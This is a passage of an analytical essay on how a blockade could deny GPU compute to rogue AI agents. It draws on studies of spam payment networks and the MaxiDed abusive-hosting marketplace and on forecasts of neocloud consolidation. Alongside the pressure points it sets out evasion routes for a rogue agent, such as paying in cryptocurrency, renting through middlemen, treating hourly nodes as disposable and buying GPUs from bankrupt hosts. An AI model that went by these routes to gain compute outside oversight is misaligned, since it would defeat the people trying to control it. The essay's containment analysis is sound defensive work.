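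Nvidia supplies nearly every host, so during a shortage it can help enforce a blockade by threatening to withhold chips. A host with idle H100s may not want more chips, so the threat has little effect. But a neocloud that needs Nvidia's financial backing still has a strong reason to do as Nvidia asks. According to josiahwaters, Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion in November 2026. The remaining commitments take effect only if the neocloud secures financing and Nvidia accepts the finished capacity.

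Nvidia has less control over chips it has already sold. The same newsletter mentions a Bloomberg report that Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre, although American law bars their sale to China.

Data-centre landlords can shut down a whole host by cutting its power, but this would also cut off its lawful customers. In April 2026 landlords had more would-be tenants than space, so they could be strict. They would be less willing to evict anyone once neoclouds began to fail and leave halls empty. Some hosts have no landlord. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and the hosts behind it, notes that several firms may supply an abusive host's building, machines and customer systems, but that in the simplest case one company owns them all.

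Large customers also have some power over neoclouds. Computer Weekly's *Gartner*, an article on the rise of neoclouds, notes that hyperscalers are among their largest customers. Microsoft could require every neocloud it rents from to join a blockade, and in a glut few of them could afford to lose its business by refusing.

Lenders, Nvidia and hyperscalers have the most influence over large hosts, which have the most to lose from a scandal and would probably comply anyway. But a small host that owns its GPUs outright and doesn't want more may depend only on a marketplace, a payment firm and perhaps a landlord.

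### The banks behind spam

Researchers have studied similar pressure on companies that supply online criminals. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the best place to interrupt the sale of drugs, fake watches and pirated software through spam. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and traced the domain names and servers behind the shops. They also placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

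The shops could easily replace their servers, since there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers, but they had far fewer banks to choose from. Thirteen banks handled the 76 purchases for which the researchers received payment details, and three of them served the shops behind over 95% of the spam. Opening a new account took days or weeks. The researchers kept buying for another four months and found only one new bank. They proposed that American card issuers refuse to pay the banks that served these shops, because issuers could update a list of those banks faster than the shops could open new accounts.

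In a glut, rented GPUs are like the servers in this study, because an agent that loses one host can quickly find another. In a shortage, replacing a node may take a week, which makes GPUs more like the bank accounts, which are also hard to replace. This suggests that a blockade of hosts works best when GPUs are scarce, and that in a glut the organisers should look for something else that agents find hard to replace.

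Brand owners soon tried going after the banks. They made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which put pressure on the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes, the businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission, for two years while this was happening. The researchers recorded what happened to their next purchase after a programme stopped using a particular merchant account.

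| Outcome of the next purchase | Accounts with no complaint | Accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through at a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Did not go through | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Complaints evidently forced programmes to change banks, but purchases failed hardly more often afterwards than when accounts closed without a complaint. Complaints did better against pirated software, where 6 of 16 purchases failed after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. For pharmacies, 4 of 32 failed after a complaint, a lower rate than without one. These numbers are small, but other evidence also shows a collapse in software sales. One programme told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and participants on underground forums wrote that the trade was over.

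McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because one large manufacturer targeted every programme and pursued each new account as it appeared. The pharmacy business was bigger and more profitable, and complaints against it were less complete. Pharmacies also began to disguise their sales. They labelled close to 90% of card payments correctly in 2010, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false label, such as groceries or cosmetics. One software seller processed its payments through a Spanish car rental agency.

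Enforcers of a compute blockade could make similar test purchases. Renting one node for an hour from each of 200 hosts would cost about $4,500 at $2.84 per GPU-hour, plus the work of inventing fake customers who look suspicious. Testing would be easiest in a glut, because enforcers can't test a sold-out host this way.

Some pharmacies tried to keep out test buyers by phoning new customers or asking for a scan of their driving licence. Honest customers disliked this, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. If a GPU host ran the same checks, it would lose ordinary business, and a rogue agent would also have to forge documents. Some programmes accepted only existing customers. A GPU host that did this would shut out any new agent.

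Switching banks also cost a programme far more than switching hosts would cost an agent. Banks held back part of a risky merchant's revenue, sometimes over $1 million, and could keep it if the account closed. An agent that rents by the hour would lose a few hours' rent and the time it takes to set up elsewhere.

An even bigger difference is that the shops were collecting money, while a rogue agent would be spending it. The shops had to accept cards because their customers had cards. Some pirated-software sellers tried PayPal and bitcoin instead, without success. A rogue agent can choose a host that accepts cryptocurrency. Payment firms may therefore do more harm to an agent's income than to its ability to pay rent, at least if it earns its money from people who pay by card. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that pressure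 on payments also limited services that flood websites with traffic for a fee, but those services too had to collect money from the public.

### A marketplace for abusive hosting

The closest precedent for defecting GPU hosts is MaxiDed, a company that rented servers to customers most hosts would have refused. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its records. In *Platforms in Everything* (2019), Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues used seven years of these records to look for weak points in the business.

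MaxiDed ran a marketplace where outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies, and each offer stated which kinds of abuse the merchant would tolerate. MaxiDed had no network of its own. When a customer paid, the merchant rented the server and MaxiDed kept a 20% fee. The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Most merchants had no reseller agreement with these companies and bought what was on public sale.

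This market had a severe oversupply. Merchants listed 14,931 servers on which they allowed abuse, and only about 20% ever sold. These servers cost just 40 to 54% more than similar ones that didn't permit abuse. The same markup would raise the October 2025 index price of an H100 from $2.84 an hour to between $3.98 and $4.37. The agent that earned $800 a day could pay at most $4.17, so a middleman's markup might take all its profit, but it would matter little to an agent that earned more.

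Fifteen hosting companies supplied half the abusive servers that MaxiDed sold. Noroozian and colleagues doubt that a blockade at those companies would have helped, because merchants could have moved to hundreds of others. The fifteen would also have found it hard to spot the problem. In a sample of servers, public records of internet addresses showed in only 24% of cases that a host had passed the addresses on to another business, and none of those records named MaxiDed.

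A middleman could rent out GPUs in the same way, and no host would think it was breaking the blockade. There are fewer GPU hosts than the 394 hosts that MaxiDed's merchants used, so a merchant that kept losing accounts would run out of places to open new ones sooner. In a shortage, it might have no GPUs to rent out.

MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and bore the loss if a hosting company shut down their server. Most took short leases and treated servers as disposable. A rogue agent that rents by the hour could do the same, as long as another node is always available.

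Pressure from payment firms made MaxiDed change how it took payments but did not stop it. PayPal became much harder to use in 2015, and MaxiDed had abandoned it by early 2018, but by then customers could pay in cryptocurrency. This fits the difference between collecting money from the public and spending it on servers, because people who want a server for abuse are more willing to learn to use bitcoin than most people shopping for cheap pills.

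Noroozian and colleagues saw more promise in raising costs. They estimate that MaxiDed made well under $280,000 in profit on $3.4 million of revenue over seven years, so a small rise in costs might have made the business unviable. A GPU middleman with similar margins could be ruined if hosts kept closing its accounts, though cheap GPUs would help it survive. Low profits alone might not have closed MaxiDed, because its owners also used it to get servers for an illegal file-sharing business that earned them much more.

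Shutting down MaxiDed ultimately took arrests and the seizure of its own servers. The merchants may well have stayed in business, since they could offer the same servers on another marketplace.

### What follows a glut

Oversupply may eventually reduce the number of hosts. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects over 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Gartner forecasts that spending on rented AI infrastructure will rise from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, but thinks this growth is too slow for most hosts to earn back the cost of their chips before better ones replace them.

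If the same proportion of the 200 hosts disappeared, about 40 would remain. If each had a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be 13%, thousands of times higher than for 200 hosts. The remaining companies would also be large. Gartner forecast in June that neoclouds would have 20% of a $267 billion market by 2030, according to IT-Online's *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (2026). Split evenly among 40 companies, that would be about $1.3 billion a year each, enough to pay for a compliance department.

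A company can stop operating independently by merging or by going bankrupt, and Gartner's forecast does not separate the two. So far there are a few signs of mergers. Radiant, owned by the investment firm Brookfield, has merged with the British host Ori, josiahwaters reports. According to IT-Online, the research firm GlobalData expects neoclouds without strong financial backing to merge or find a buyer, and thinks this will happen faster if Lambda and Nscale fail to go public successfully.

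Microsoft is cutting its neocloud partners down to a few key suppliers while it builds more capacity of its own, according to josiahwaters, who cites CNBC. The cuts may well push some of the dropped neoclouds into mergers. Until then, though, a dropped neocloud could have thousands of idle GPUs, debts to pay and one fewer important customer to offend, which would make it more likely to defect from a blockade.

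IT Brew's *Say goodbye to cloud ‘super vendor’ supremacy* (2026), however, reports that David Smith, also of Gartner, told a conference in October that customers would use more cloud providers, from more places. One reason he gave was that governments and companies want to control their own data. Some neoclouds already promise customers protection from foreign legal claims. A blockade that relied on American law would be hard to enforce against such hosts, even if the total number of hosts fell.

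Bankruptcy could spread GPUs among more owners, though this is less likely for the largest hosts. josiahwaters reports that banks are arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and tied to a contract with Meta. If CoreWeave failed, its creditors would have good reason to keep those GPUs together and running for Meta. A small host's servers are much easier to sell one by one. If a host with 64 nodes went bankrupt, the nodes could go to 64 different owners, and Nvidia's sales records would still list the bankrupt company.

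Even a small share of the market's GPUs could be a large number for a rogue agent. In the illustrative market of one million GPUs, the smallest hosts would have about 50,000. If a tenth of these went to owners who were not on any list, those owners would have 5,000 GPUs, more than 30 times as many as an agent could rent for $10,000 a day. They would have bought the GPUs cheaply and might have no lender. But most of them would need a marketplace to find renters, and the marketplace could refuse to list them or close the agent's account.
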